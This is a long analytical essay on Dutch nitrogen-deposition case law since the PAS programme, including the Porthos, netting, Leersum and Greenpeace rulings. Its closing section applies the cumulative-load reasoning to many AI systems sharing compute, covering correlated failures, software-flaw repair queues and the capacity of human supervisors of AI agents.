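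When 5% or less of the room for small projects remained on any hectare of sensitive habitat within a site, the upper limit for that site fell from 1 mol to 0.05 mol.

The 5,000 projects in the example would all have been below the lower threshold, so nobody would have had to report them. The PAS reserved room for the deposition from such projects as a group. Suppose officials expected their measures to reduce deposition on the heath by 400 mol and reserved half of that reduction for the small projects. All 5,000 projects could go ahead, and at the end of the six years the heath would receive 1,300 mol, which is still too much but 200 less than at the start.

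The calculation fails if the reduction is smaller than expected. If the measures achieve only 150 mol, the heath ends up receiving 1,550 mol, more than at the start. Timing also matters, because small projects could use their room from the first day. If they all started early and the measures had achieved only 100 mol after three years, the heath would then be receiving 1,600 mol.

The government had allowed for some of these risks. It calculated that the source measures would reduce ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but relied on a reduction of only 6.4 kilotonnes by 2021. It also assumed high economic growth to avoid underestimating new emissions, and limited the share of the room for ordinary permits that authorities could hand out in the first three years. If annual monitoring showed poor results, the government could add measures or withdraw unused room.

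These precautions did not resolve a mismatch in duration. An allotment of room was in principle valid indefinitely, but many restoration measures work only temporarily, and site managers cannot repeat some of them often.

### The Court of Justice's conditions

The conservation group Werkgroep Behoud de Peel challenged permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted to six livestock farms in December 2015. The farms' ammonia reached the Peel, which has protected raised bogs. One permit was for a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add as much as 2.99 mol per hectare. Another was for an existing farm with 50,000 poultry, whose emissions the province treated as part of the background.

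The Council of State referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2017, together with a dispute about farms in two other provinces. The Council had found gaps in the government's evidence, but it expected the programme to be compatible with the Directive.

The Court answered on 7 November 2018 in two joined cases (CJEU, *Gevoegde zaken C-293/17 en C-294/17*, 2018). Nitrogen deposition on the sites concerned already exceeded the critical load (Landmark Chambers, *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*).

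The Court held that authorities may grant permits on the basis of an earlier assessment of a total amount of nitrogen, rejecting the conservation group's argument that every project needs its own assessment and consent. It accepted that a programme-wide assessment is better suited to studying cumulative effects, but required it to meet the same standard as an assessment of one project. A national court must examine the science thoroughly and be sure that it shows, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that none of the projects will harm a site's integrity.

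This condition makes sense. If an assessment proves that a hectare of heath can take another 200 mol of nitrogen, it also covers any group of projects that together add no more than 200 mol there, so studying each project's nitrogen separately would add nothing. But an error in the programme's assessment affects every permit based on it.

**Exemptions for small projects.** The Court allowed projects below a threshold to go ahead without individual consent, but only if an assessment had already removed reasonable scientific doubt about their effects. A small contribution does not by itself show that a project is harmless. In the example, the government could exempt projects that each add 0.04 mol only if it had shown that all 5,000 together would not harm the heath.

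An assessment may count the expected benefits of a measure only if they are certain at the time of the assessment. They are not certain if nobody has worked out how the measure will produce them, or if scientists cannot yet identify or quantify them with certainty. The Court applied this rule to every kind of improvement in the PAS, including trends unrelated to the programme. It had reasoned similarly about the new meadow in *Briels* and the fish ladder at Moorburg, but the PAS relied on a national forecast. As at Moorburg, a plan to monitor the results did not make up for the lack of certainty.

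The Court held that authorities cannot justify permits for projects that harm a site by citing the benefits of measures that Article 6(1) and (2) already require there. At the Dutch hearing, the conservation group argued that the state could not use such measures as a bargaining chip.

The Court added that if a habitat's conservation status is unfavourable, the room to authorise activities that could affect it is necessarily limited. Kokott, who was also the Advocate General in this case, had advised that a fall in total deposition is not enough to justify new emissions if the habitats still receive too much nitrogen.

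In the example, the heath needs a reduction of 429 mol to reach its critical load. If that is the target, a reduction of 400 mol leaves no room for new projects. A reduction of 500 mol that had already taken place would leave 71 mol, enough for 1,775 projects of 0.04 mol each. The actual rule is less mechanical, because the critical load is not an absolute limit and a habitat's condition also depends on other factors.

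### Why the programme's assessment failed

The Council of State applied these conditions on 29 May 2019 and revised its earlier view of the programme. It found faults in the assessment of every group of expected benefits. The table lists the main faults.

| Expected benefit | What the government relied on | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner barns | 1.4 kilotonnes less ammonia a year by 2021 | The rules applied only when a farmer built, replaced or extended a barn |
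| Better manure spreading | 2.0 kilotonnes less | Three quarters of this depended on a ban planned for 2017, which took effect in 2019 |
| Changes to feed and management | 3.0 kilotonnes less | Farmers took part voluntarily |
| Habitat restoration | More resilient habitats | Many measures had not been carried out, and their results were uncertain |
| Trends unrelated to the programme | For example, 40% less nitrogen oxide from traffic by 2020 | The forecast included policies that nobody had yet adopted |
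| Farms closing down | Part of the emissions that would stop | Officials could not predict the effect on each hectare |

The government repeatedly could not say where the reductions would occur. AERIUS divides the country into one-hectare hexagons, and the Raad van State required officials to quantify the benefits with certainty for each one. National emissions may fall while deposition on a particular heath rises, for example if a hundred farms elsewhere install cleaner barns but one farm beside the heath expands.

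The forecast for barns also depended on the number of animals. When officials made the assessment, the law capped the number of pigs and poultry but not dairy cattle. Farmers kept more cows, and in 2016, the programme's first full year, agricultural ammonia emissions were 3.2 kilotonnes above the reference level. This supported the judges' doubts about the forecast.

Some evidence also contradicted the general downward trend in ammonia. Reported emissions had fallen until 2013, but measured concentrations in the air had been rising since 2005. The public health institute RIVM attributed about three quarters of the difference to factors such as changes in atmospheric chemistry and the weather. A recalculation meant to explain the rest showed that emissions had hardly fallen between 2005 and 2016. The judges did not need to decide which figures were right, because doubt about whether emissions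 had fallen also made it uncertain that they would continue to fall.

The evidence on restoration was even weaker. The government's scientific report graded each measure as "proven", "rule of thumb" or "hypothesis", the last being for ideas that had hardly been tried in practice. Even a proven measure could have a different effect in a particular place, and some measures needed ten years or more to work. By the end of March 2018, almost halfway through the programme, site managers had completed only about 30% of the simpler measures.

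Many benefits would not have counted even if they had been certain. The Peel bogs were in moderate condition and nitrogen deposition there was far above their critical load, so the judges found it plausible that the bogs needed the planned measures just to avoid getting worse. The state therefore had to take those measures anyway. When parliament discussed the law behind the PAS, it was told that officials could not separate the measures that fulfilled the state's own duties from those that offset new projects, and that the distinction did not matter. Under the Court's judgment, the distinction was decisive, because measures the state already had to take could not offset new projects.

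The last fault of the PAS was that authorities could allocate room for new deposition before existing deposition had fallen, which is why the conservation group called it a programme on credit. The province accepted that emissions might rise before they fell, but argued that the rise would be temporary. The Council of State held that a reduction must take effect before the new activity can do harm, so the PAS would have failed on this ground even if all its forecasts had been accurate.

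Parts of the ruling are severe. The government published the barn rules in June 2015, and they took effect on 1 August, a month after the programme began. The judges refused to count them partly because they were not yet in force, even though they were clearly coming. The ruling did not depend on this timing, since the effect of the rules was also uncertain. The judges' objections to voluntary promises and unadopted policies are much harder to answer. The government could have avoided many of these problems by waiting for nitrogen deposition to fall before it allocated any room for new deposition, but then it would have had little to offer farmers and builders in 2015.

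### Permits and notifications after the ruling

Dutch law allowed no direct appeal against the programme, so the Council of State did not formally annul it. While deciding on the six farms, the judges declared two parts of the rules non-binding: the list of 118 sites and the article that set the thresholds. Authorities could then no longer grant permits by referring to the programme's assessment, and the province had to decide again on all six farms.

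An existing farm kept its permit if the deadline for challenging it had passed, even though the permit was based on the same faulty assessment. Farms that had only notified the authorities had no such protection, because a notification is not an official decision and so cannot become final.

More than 3,300 notified activities therefore still needed consent, according to a letter from the agriculture minister cited in *The impact of the Division's PAN decision on the permissibility of nitrogen*, an article by the law firm Stibbe. Activities below 0.05 mol also lost their exemption. These had never required notification, so they are not among the 3,300.

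Farms that deposited more than 1 mol kept their permits if these were final, while farms that deposited less were left without permission. The law treats them differently because outsiders can challenge a permit before it becomes final, but the notifications had given outsiders no decision to challenge. The result is still hard to defend as fair, because the farms left without permission had done everything the law required of them.

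Even final permits were not completely secure. Stibbe noted that the Council of State had already asked the Court of Justice whether final decisions that conflict with EU law can stand, and that authorities can revoke permits in some cases.

The ruling also affected projects unrelated to farming. In answer to questions about a planned biomass power station near Amsterdam, the government confirmed that pending applications could no longer use the PAS (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, 2019). In a letter of 11 June, the minister described immediate and serious consequences for businesses and for official plans on flood protection, infrastructure, housing and climate (Tweede Kamer, *Voortgang Natura 2000*, 2019).

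The number of stalled projects is less clear than the number of businesses that had filed notifications, because the effect varied from place to place. A project could still go ahead if its nitrogen reached only habitats where deposition was below the critical load. Others needed an individual assessment before they could continue, and this could lead to a delay or a refusal.

The Court had also considered whether grazing cattle and spreading manure can count as projects, and the Council of State ruled on this separately on the same day. After that ruling, the general exemption for these activities was no longer valid, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019). This routine farm work could now require a permit.

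### What the judgments left possible

The two judgments did not prohibit all new nitrogen emissions, or every programme for managing them.

| Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|
| Permits based on the PAS assessment | Permits based on a project's own assessment, or on a programme that meets the same standard |
| Thresholds based only on the small size of each contribution | Thresholds based on proof that all the contributions together are harmless |
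| Room based on reductions that are only expected | Room based on reductions that have certainly taken place |
| Offsetting new projects with measures the state owes the site anyway | Offsetting them with additional measures, once the site's preservation is secure |
| Monitoring as a substitute for certainty | Monitoring to detect deterioration, so that the state can act on it |

The Council of State also said that when the size of a benefit is uncertain, officials may calculate a minimum and a maximum and count no more than the minimum, provided that the minimum is certain even in bad conditions. The judges thought the manure rules might meet this test, because such rules affect every farm as soon as they are in force. Officials would still have to show what the rules achieve on each hectare and take account of farmers who break them.

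Technical safeguards are easier to rely on in an assessment than ecological ones. Officials can take account of a noise barrier that is part of a project before it is built, as long as its effect is certain, but a new feeding area for birds generally has to exist already because its success depends on how plants and animals respond. A farmer may therefore find it easier to rely on installing an air filter than on restoring a bog, but would still have to prove that the filter works.

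A proponent could also try to offset new emissions against emissions that stop elsewhere, a method called netting that Dutch courts later restricted. Projects that failed the no-adverse-effect test could still seek the exception in Article 6(4). Stibbe thought some of the PAS priority projects might qualify as serving an overriding public interest. A private farm extension would have a much weaker claim.

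A new programme like the PAS would be difficult to design, even though the Court had allowed such programmes in principle. The Council of State concluded that Article 6(3) does not permit a programme that promises to restore nature over time while making new activities possible immediately. It considered programmes more useful for carrying out the state's own duties to maintain and restore its sites. On badly overloaded sites, that could mean years of reducing nitrogen before authorities had any room for new projects.

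## Dutch rulings since 2019: exemptions, netting and a court-ordered target

After the Council of State's PAS ruling in May 2019, projects near sites overloaded with nitrogen still had two ways to avoid needing a nature permit, the Dutch consent under Article 6(3). The government exempted emissions from construction work, and businesses could offset new emissions against those they already had permission for, which is called internal netting. The Council of State ended the exemption in 2022 and restricted netting in 2024. In 2025 a civil court ordered the state to reduce the nitrogen load. Valkering (2024), in *Overzichtskroniek stikstofjurisprudentie sinds de PAS-uitspraken*, counted more than 700 nitrogen rulings in the five years after the PAS judgment, nearly three a week.

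### Porthos: an invalid exemption and a harmless project

Porthos is a project to store carbon dioxide from Rotterdam's port industry in empty gas fields under the North Sea. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, it could store 10% of that industry's yearly emissions. Building the pipeline and compressor station and converting a gas platform require ships and machines that emit nitrogen oxides.

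Ministers relied on the construction exemption when they approved Porthos in September 2021. Consultants had written an appropriate assessment the year before, but the ministers did not base the plan on it. Mobilisation for the Environment (MOB), a campaign group, appealed, and in November 2022 the Council of State refused to apply the exemption because the general screening behind it was inadequate.

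The developers had meanwhile commissioned the consultancy Arcadis to study Porthos alone. In its final judgment of August 2023, the Raad van State (2023) treated this study as a screening, so Porthos never had to pass the no-adverse-effect test. Instead, the developers had to show from objective information that a significant effect could be ruled out.

Arcadis calculated the nitrogen deposition on eight protected sites within 25 kilometres, parts of which were already above the critical load. Construction would add between 0.01 and 0.57 mol per hectare a year for two years. At 14 grams per mol, the worst-affected hectare would receive about 16 grams in total. Arcadis then considered three ways in which this could do harm:

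- Nitrogen in the air can damage plants directly, and lichens are especially sensitive. Arcadis ruled out measurable damage from such a small, temporary increase.
- Nitrogen in the soil feeds some plants more than others. Arcadis found that the extra amount would not measurably change how fast individual plants grew, so no species would crowd out another.
- Nitrogen acidifies the soil. Dunes with little lime can reach a tipping point at which they no longer neutralise acid, and the vegetation then declines quickly. Arcadis expected the extra nitrogen to cause this almost nowhere, and at worst on a few square metres.

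It then checked these conclusions against the condition of each overloaded habitat in the eight sites.

MOB argued that any increase on an overloaded habitat requires a full assessment. The judges disagreed, because the effect depends on the site and the project. MOB also wanted soil research to find out how close the dunes were to a tipping point. Arcadis's ecologist replied that this would require a sample from every square metre, and that the vegetation showed no sign that large areas were about to tip. The judges accepted this. They held that a screening must be based on knowledge of the site, but that the authority need not order every possible study.

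The judges annulled the approvals because the ministers had relied on the exemption, but kept their legal effects in place, so construction could begin. Approving the same emissions was unlawful in 2022 but lawful in 2023 because somebody had examined them in the meantime.

Arcadis had assumed that construction would take two years, but this was still not guaranteed. MOB wanted temporary permits to guarantee it, but the judges held that the permits could not include a time limit for that purpose.

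They also rejected MOB's concern that 0.57 mol would become a general threshold, since every new project needs its own analysis. But separate analyses can miss the accumulation the PAS was meant to address. A hundred projects like Porthos would add up to 114 mol per hectare, even if an ecologist correctly found each one's effect too small to measure.

The judges answered that each new study must start from the site's condition at the time, which will reflect earlier deposition. That may detect the accumulation only after the vegetation has changed. The law also requires authorities to consider the combined effects of projects, and MOB named four others that it said should have been assessed together with Porthos. The ministers explained why none of them mattered, partly because the construction periods would not overlap, and MOB did not contest the explanation. Different timing is a weak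 reason by itself, because the judges had accepted that temporary deposition stays in the soil.

### Netting before and after December 2024

On 18 December 2024 the Council of State decided two cases from the province of Noord-Brabant. Rendac, which processes dead livestock, wanted to convert a boiler and add a biogas engine. To show that its emissions would not rise, it could count two permitted installations that it had never built. The Amer power station had closed one of its two coal-fired units, and was adding gas boilers and switching entirely to biomass.

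Under the earlier case law, the authority's screening compared a business's planned emissions with its permitted emissions. If there was no net increase in deposition on overloaded habitats, the business did not need a nature permit. A lower court had objected that this conflicted with the state's duty under Article 6(2) to prevent deterioration. According to *Netherlands further locked in*, a briefing on the two rulings by the law firm Stibbe, the Council rejected this argument but changed its case law because ending or reducing an existing activity counts as mitigation, which the EU's Court of Justice does not let authorities consider at screening.

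Suppose a farm has permission for three barns, each of which would add 10 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year to an overloaded heath. The farmer has built only two, so the farm adds 20 mol. The farmer now wants a third barn of a different design, which would add 9 mol and bring the total to 29.

| | Old rule | New rule, farm has only an environmental permit | New rule, farm has a nature permit |
|---|---|---|---|
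| Planned deposition | 29 mol | 29 mol | 29 mol |
| Deposition the farmer may subtract | 30 mol | 20 mol | 30 mol, if the farmer could still build the third barn |
| Increase on paper | None | 9 mol | None |
| New nature permit needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Additionality requirement applies | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the old rule, actual deposition could rise by 9 mol without a permit, although lower courts disagreed about how far unbuilt installations counted. Under the new rule, the province has to screen all three barns at 29 mol without subtracting anything. On an overloaded heath, the province will often be unable to rule out a significant effect, and the farmer then needs an appropriate assessment.

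The last column shows that the Council still allows the reuse of unused permission. A farm with a nature permit may count a barn that was permitted but never built, though the province can set a stricter policy, for example by cancelling part of the unused permission. The same limits now apply to external netting, in which a farmer offsets new emissions against emissions that stop at another business.

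There are two exceptions. A business that continues the same project does not need a new permit, but the Council expects this to be rare, since even modernising to meet new safety rules may change a project. The authority may also count standard measures that are compulsory for every project of that kind, as in the Irish housing case *Eco Advocacy*.

### Additionality and the goats of Leersum

The additionality requirement is the hardest part of the new rule for applicants. If a farmer closes a barn and removes 10 mol of deposition, the heath may need that reduction to stop deteriorating. The farmer can use the reduction for a new barn only if other measures already secure the heath's preservation and its recovery remains possible. The authority must explain what those measures are, when it will carry them out and when it expects them to work.

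The requirement also covers the parts of the business that stay the same. In the example, the farmer has to justify the 20 mol from the two existing barns as well as the new 9 mol. This may discourage improvements, because a farmer who replaces an old barn with a cleaner one may have to justify the whole farm's emissions, but could keep using the old barn under the old permit.

The case of a goat farm in Leersum, close to two Natura 2000 sites, shows how demanding this can be. According to Heuvelrug Natuurlijk's *Raad van State vernietigt natuurvergunning geitenhouderij in Leersum* (2026), a local nature blog's account of the ruling, the farm received a permit in 2016 for 840 goats and 275 young goats. In 2019 it applied to build a new barn and reduce the herd to 800 goats and 160 young goats. The province of Utrecht decided in 2021 that the farm did not need a new permit, because deposition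 would not rise above the permitted level. After the 2024 rulings the province had to reconsider, and in June 2025 it granted a permit.

On 11 November 2026 the Council of State annulled both decisions. The province had pointed to national and provincial measures, including nature restoration programmes and a scheme to buy out livestock farms. But it had not shown how far nitrogen deposition had to fall, what each measure would contribute or when. It had also left out a nitrogen-sensitive habitat in the Binnenveld, one of the sites concerned.

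The farm may still get a permit if the province can fill these gaps. According to the farming-press report *Raad van State haalt natuurvergunning voor geitenhouderij Leersum onderuit* (Nieuwe Oogst, 2026), the farm must first commission extensive research. But a farmer can supply research only about the farm and its surroundings, so the province and the government have to supply a credible plan for nitrogen from other sources.

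The stricter approach has spread to local planning. In October 2026 the Council of State told the municipality of Ede to give better reasons for letting a veal farm expand, although it had provisionally approved the expansion. Nieuwe Oogst's *Raad van State eist extra motivering voor forse uitbreiding kalverhouderij in Ede* (2026) attributes the change to stricter case law on netting in zoning plans since the start of the year.

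### Why the netting rule reaches back to 2020

The Council applied the new rule immediately to pending cases, and also to activities that had begun since 1 January 2020. These include projects whose owners had applied for a permit and were officially told they did not need one. These owners had followed the law as the country's highest administrative court then interpreted it, and may now be operating without a required permit.

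The Council softened this with a transition period until 1 January 2030. Until then, authorities may not act against a business merely because it lacks a nature permit, if the activity physically began between the start of 2020 and the start of 2025 and the owner could rely on the old case law. The owner must use the time to obtain a permit or change the activity so that it does not need one.

This is more generous than the treatment of farms that had only notified the authorities under the PAS, since those farms lost their legal basis immediately. But five years may not be enough, because the owners must also meet the additionality requirement. Many will therefore depend on provinces producing the kind of plan that Utrecht could not show for Leersum.

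### Greenpeace and the order to reduce the total

Permit rules deal mainly with new or changed activities, so deposition on an overloaded heath would still be too high even if a province refused every application nearby. The state is responsible for reducing it under Article 6(1) and (2), and Greenpeace sued because the Dutch state was not doing so.

On 22 January 2025 the district court in The Hague (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2025) ordered the state to bring at least half the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature below its critical load by 31 December 2030, a target already set in Dutch law. According to CMS's *Hague court rules in favour of Greenpeace in biodiversity litigation* (2025), the court also criticised the government for withdrawing policies and funding. Houthoff's *Rechtbank Den Haag veroordeelt Staat om de stikstofdepositie significant te beperken* calls it the first judgment to order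 the state to reduce nitrogen by a set percentage in a set year.

The state must also give priority to the most vulnerable nature, which it had not done before. Without this condition, the cheapest way to meet the target would be to work on places just above their critical load. Cutting a hectare's excess from 20 mol to zero would count in full, while cutting a bog's excess from 600 mol to 100 would not count at all, even if the bog were close to disappearing.

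If the state misses the target, it must pay a penalty of €10 million, about 0.05% of the €20 billion that the cabinet now plans to spend on the problem. The order's force therefore depends more on the expectation that a government obeys its courts than on the penalty.

The state appealed, as did Stikstofclaim, a foundation that had joined the case on the state's side, but no appeal judgment had appeared by early December 2026. The order applies in the meantime. Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026) reports that Greenpeace has also filed objections and wants the court to protect more nature than the first judgment did. In November, Greenpeace said it did not expect the government's latest plans to strengthen the state's case, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *‘Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker’* (2026).

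Even full compliance would leave up to half the sensitive area above its critical load at the end of 2030. Projects that affect those places would still face the same difficulties as the Leersum farm.

### The government's plans in December 2026

On 3 November 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that would replace the targets based on critical loads with emission targets for farming, industry and transport. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the official announcement, calls the critical load in the law a "moving target" and argues that sectors have more control over their emissions. The deadline is 2035, with a first measurement in early 2028 and further action if progress is too slow.

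A farmer can control a barn's emissions more easily than the deposition on a heath, which also depends on neighbours' emissions and the wind. But the change would bring back a problem that helped to defeat the PAS, because a national fall in emissions does not guarantee a fall in deposition on any particular heath. A Dutch statute also cannot change Article 6(3), so provinces would still have to apply its test to each site. If parliament abolishes the 2030 target, the appeal court may have to decide whether the Directive alone is enough to support the order in the Greenpeace case.

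The cabinet mainly addresses the problem of location by creating zones around vulnerable nature. Provinces have until September 2028 to write their own plans for these zones. Otherwise national rules will apply, including an average limit of 1.5 livestock units (roughly one and a half dairy cows) per hectare. EenVandaag's *Stikstofwet gepresenteerd* (2026) notes that provinces received a similar task a few years ago, which led to resentment about money and how much discretion they had.

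Most builders are waiting for the plan's lower limit for calculated deposition, below which a project would not need a permit. The cabinet wants to introduce it on 1 July 2027, six months earlier than planned, and expects it to help housing projects and many of the farms that had notified under the PAS.

A limit of this kind has to avoid the mistake of the PAS thresholds. Tiny amounts of nitrogen may be harmful together even if software cannot trace any one of them to a single building site. The cabinet seems to recognise this, as it will not introduce the limit until the targets and measures are final, the rules for the zones are formally in place, and there are binding measures against regional increases in deposition. Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) describes these as hard conditions that the government still has to meet in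 time.

It is uncertain whether they would be enough. A formally adopted rule is firmer than the voluntary promises in the PAS, but the Council of State also required certainty about results. If the limit takes effect in July 2027 and the zone plans follow in September 2028, small projects could again use room before the reductions have been made.

EU law may also change, but neither the Commission's stress test of the nature directives nor the European Parliament's vote for faster environmental assessments has yet changed Article 6(3). Faster procedures could have helped Porthos, where the evidence was favourable and the dispute took nearly two years. They would do little for the Leersum farm, because the province lacked a plan that would satisfy the judges. Only a weaker test or a fall in nitrogen deposition would remove that obstacle.

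### Costs and ecological results

Most of the €20 billion is public funding for change, and a large part is meant for farmers who innovate, farm less intensively, move or stop farming. More than €9 billion is available for the zones. Climate minister Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) writes in a letter to parliament, *Onderbouwing stikstofmaatregelen industrie (3.1. CW)*, that the 2027 budget proposes €125 million for nitrogen measures in industry.

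These sums can't all be attributed to strict permit rules, because Article 6(2) would require the state to reduce nitrogen even if nobody applied to build anything. The burden specific to the permit rules is delay, and Porthos gives some idea of its size. The final judgment came 23 months after the first approvals. If the project would otherwise have started that much sooner, then in each year of delay up to a tenth of the port industry's yearly emissions went into the air instead of under the sea. The farms that notified under the PAS have waited much longer. Seven years after the 2019 ruling, the cabinet was still offering many of them a solution for the following summer.

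The ecological results so far are disappointing. According to Heuvelrug Natuurlijk, the court in the Leersum case accepted as established that several habitats in the Binnenveld and the Veluwe, a large area of forest and heath, are deteriorating or at risk of deteriorating. These habitats include wet grasslands, quaking bogs, drifting sands and old oak woods. Nitrogen deposition has to fall to prevent further decline. In the Greenpeace case, the court found that the state had not done enough to stop deterioration and was not meeting its nitrogen targets.

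Seven years of strict decisions about new projects have not been enough to restore these habitats, because most of the nitrogen comes from existing activities. Deposition might still have been higher without the permit rules, so this does not prove that they failed.

### Do the rules block harmless projects?

Critics can point to Porthos and Leersum. Porthos would put 16 grams of nitrogen on a hectare and would help to limit climate change, yet it spent almost two years in court. In the Leersum case, a farmer who wanted to keep 14% fewer goats lost the permit. Neither project would noticeably have changed the condition of a habitat, and the effort spent on them could have gone into reducing large sources of nitrogen.

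By contrast, Valentijn Wösten, a lawyer who represented MOB in the Porthos case, argues in *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State* (2026) that authorities have issued far too many permits, especially for livestock, and that the state cannot restore nature without cutting them back. In his view, applicants are stuck because governments avoided that decision for years. A court in the centre of the country made a similar complaint on the day of the netting rulings. Stibbe quotes its finding that nobody could explain to society why the government still had made no clear choice and had no concrete plans.

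Wösten has an interest in the outcome, but the structure of the rules supports the argument. A barn that fails the test beside an overloaded heath can pass beside one well below its critical load, because the total load is different. The individual farmer has almost no influence over that total.

The critics are still right that the burden falls on the wrong people. The goat farmer cannot write Utrecht's nitrogen plan, just as the Irish wind farm companies could not adopt conservation objectives for the Blackwater Callows. The judges accept this because otherwise nature would bear the risk, but placing the burden on farmers and companies gives the authority only an indirect reason to act.

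The Raad van State may soon ask the EU's Court of Justice about the additionality requirement. According to its *Livestream zitting over verzoeken om prejudiciële vragen over Europese Habitatrichtlijn* (2026), it held a hearing on 27 October about whether to refer questions on Article 6(3). Parties in disputes over Schiphol airport and a dairy farm in Eelde had requested the referral. The Raad van State planned to discuss both additionality and when a changed activity is still the same project. Wösten reports that the agriculture minister, in the Schiphol case, opposes using new applications to intervene in permits the state has already granted. If the Court of Justice agreed with the minister, businesses could net against their existing emissions much more easily, and the state would have to find the reductions elsewhere.

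## Many AI systems on shared compute: carrying over the nitrogen rulings

In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon Web Services over seven years. Amazon was already Anthropic's main cloud provider, so two competing developers of frontier models now rent chips from the same company. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

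A regulator who assessed AI models one at a time could approve forty of them without considering their combined effects. The Dutch courts dealt with the same problem when thousands of farms and building sites each added a little nitrogen to heathland that already had too much. No AI law contains a rule like theirs, so applying the nitrogen rulings to AI is a matter of inference.

### What the load falls on

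Shared compute corresponds to the barns in the Dutch cases, but critical loads are set for the habitats that receive nitrogen, not the barns that emit it. The same chips can model proteins in the morning and search a water company's software for flaws in the afternoon. Dutch officials could limit a barn's emissions only because they could calculate how much nitrogen reached each hectare of heath, and ecologists knew roughly how much the heath could tolerate.

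A limit on many AI systems also needs a receiving object, something that bears their combined effects and can bear only so much. There are at least four candidates: the habitats and power grids around data centres, the services that depend on AI, the people who repair software, and the people who supervise AI agents.

The Habitats Directive applies directly, rather than by analogy, to data centres' effects on habitats. Data centres have emergency diesel generators, which emit nitrogen oxides. If two data centres stand near the same heath, Article 6(3) requires the authority to consider their emissions together, along with those of other projects, whatever software the data centres run.

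Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and require an environmental assessment before releasing a model as well as before a major expansion of infrastructure. They cite a McKinsey projection that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, and that AI could take around 70% of their capacity. Their assessment would weigh social benefits against environmental costs, which Article 6(3) does not allow. It would also be hard to do for a model, because a cloud company can send a model's work to whichever data centre has spare chips. For physical effects, it makes more sense to approve the building and its power connection than the model.

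Power grids come closest to having a critical load, since engineers know how much power a line can carry. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for this reason. But even on a grid, adding up megawatts is not enough. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own generators at almost the same moment. Each was sensibly protecting itself, but together they endangered the grid by leaving it with about 1,500 megawatts more than its customers were using, and the operators had to reduce generation quickly.

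AI services can fail together in much the same way. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude. A hospital that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. The relevant capacity here is the number of simultaneous failures the hospital can cope with.

The people who maintain widely used software have a more measurable limit. Anthropic already considers verifying and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, to be the bottleneck. Suppose the maintainers of some hospital software can deal with 500 reported flaws a month and receive 450. In the simplest model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and repairs vary in length, the average time from report to repair is:

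1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (500 − 450) of a month, or 0.6 days.

A new AI model leads to 30 more reports a month, and the average rises to 1.5 days. A second model adds 15 reports, and the average rises to six days. A third adds ten, bringing the total to 505, and the backlog grows for as long as reports arrive at that rate. The third model adds the fewest reports but does the most damage because there was so little spare capacity left.

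The reports are useful, since the flaws existed before anyone found them. The danger is that an attacker with a similar AI model could find a reported flaw before anyone repairs it.

Supervisors can be overloaded too. An engineer who can properly check 60 requests a day might cope with two agents that each make 25. A third agent would bring the total to 75, and the engineer would probably start approving some without reading them. Each developer could still truthfully show that its own agent made a manageable number of requests.

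This kind of load has no accepted unit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents, and gives figures from inside the company. That is a start, but the overloaded engineer may well work for a customer that uses agents from several developers, none of which knows about the others.

### Forty systems with a shared fault

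Suppose forty AI systems each have a 0.1% chance of a severe failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. If every failure comes from one shared fault, such as a bad update to the servers they all run on, the chance is only 0.1%, but all forty fail together.

The expected number of failures is 0.04 a year either way, and an assessor who studied any one system would find the same 0.1% annual chance of failure. Which arrangement is worse depends on what the failures do. If each one hurts only that system's own customers, the two are about equally harmful in the long run. But suppose the systems direct ambulances in forty cities, and neighbouring cities can cover for up to five failures at once. The chance of more than five failures in a year is then about four in a trillion if the systems are independent,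 but one in a thousand if they share the fault.

Most real systems would lie in between. If a fifth of each system's risk came from the shared fault, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 3.2%. The chance of losing all forty would be one in 5,000, far higher than for independent systems. A regulator who looked only at the total number of past failures would hardly notice the difference.

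Nitrogen is simpler than AI risk because it adds up. Forty barns that each add 1 mol per hectare together add 40 mol, regardless of the order in which they were built, so Dutch officials could keep accounts of it. The combined risk from several AI models can be less than the sum of their individual risks. In the earlier example of five equally dangerous models, releasing one did nearly as much harm as releasing all five. One model can also repair flaws that another would have helped an attacker exploit.

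The combined risk from several AI systems can also be much greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 1% of the time, and another model has these rates reversed. An attacker with either model alone succeeds in 0.9% of attempts. An attacker with both can use each model for the step it does well and succeed in 81% of attempts.

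Combinations of systems can cause harm without any attacker. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee tells it they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response based on a crisis plan. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress, although no single component obviously went wrong.

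Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which an inspector can no longer pick out the bad ingredient. They want auditors to examine how the components interact as well as test the models. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often such cascades occur. But it suggests that a Dutch-style ledger would suit only some of the receiving objects. Officials could add up megawatts or reported flaws, but for failures and attacks they would need a map of what the systems share, such as a cloud provider, an underlying model, a safety filter or an update procedure.

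### The nitrogen rules on a full repair queue
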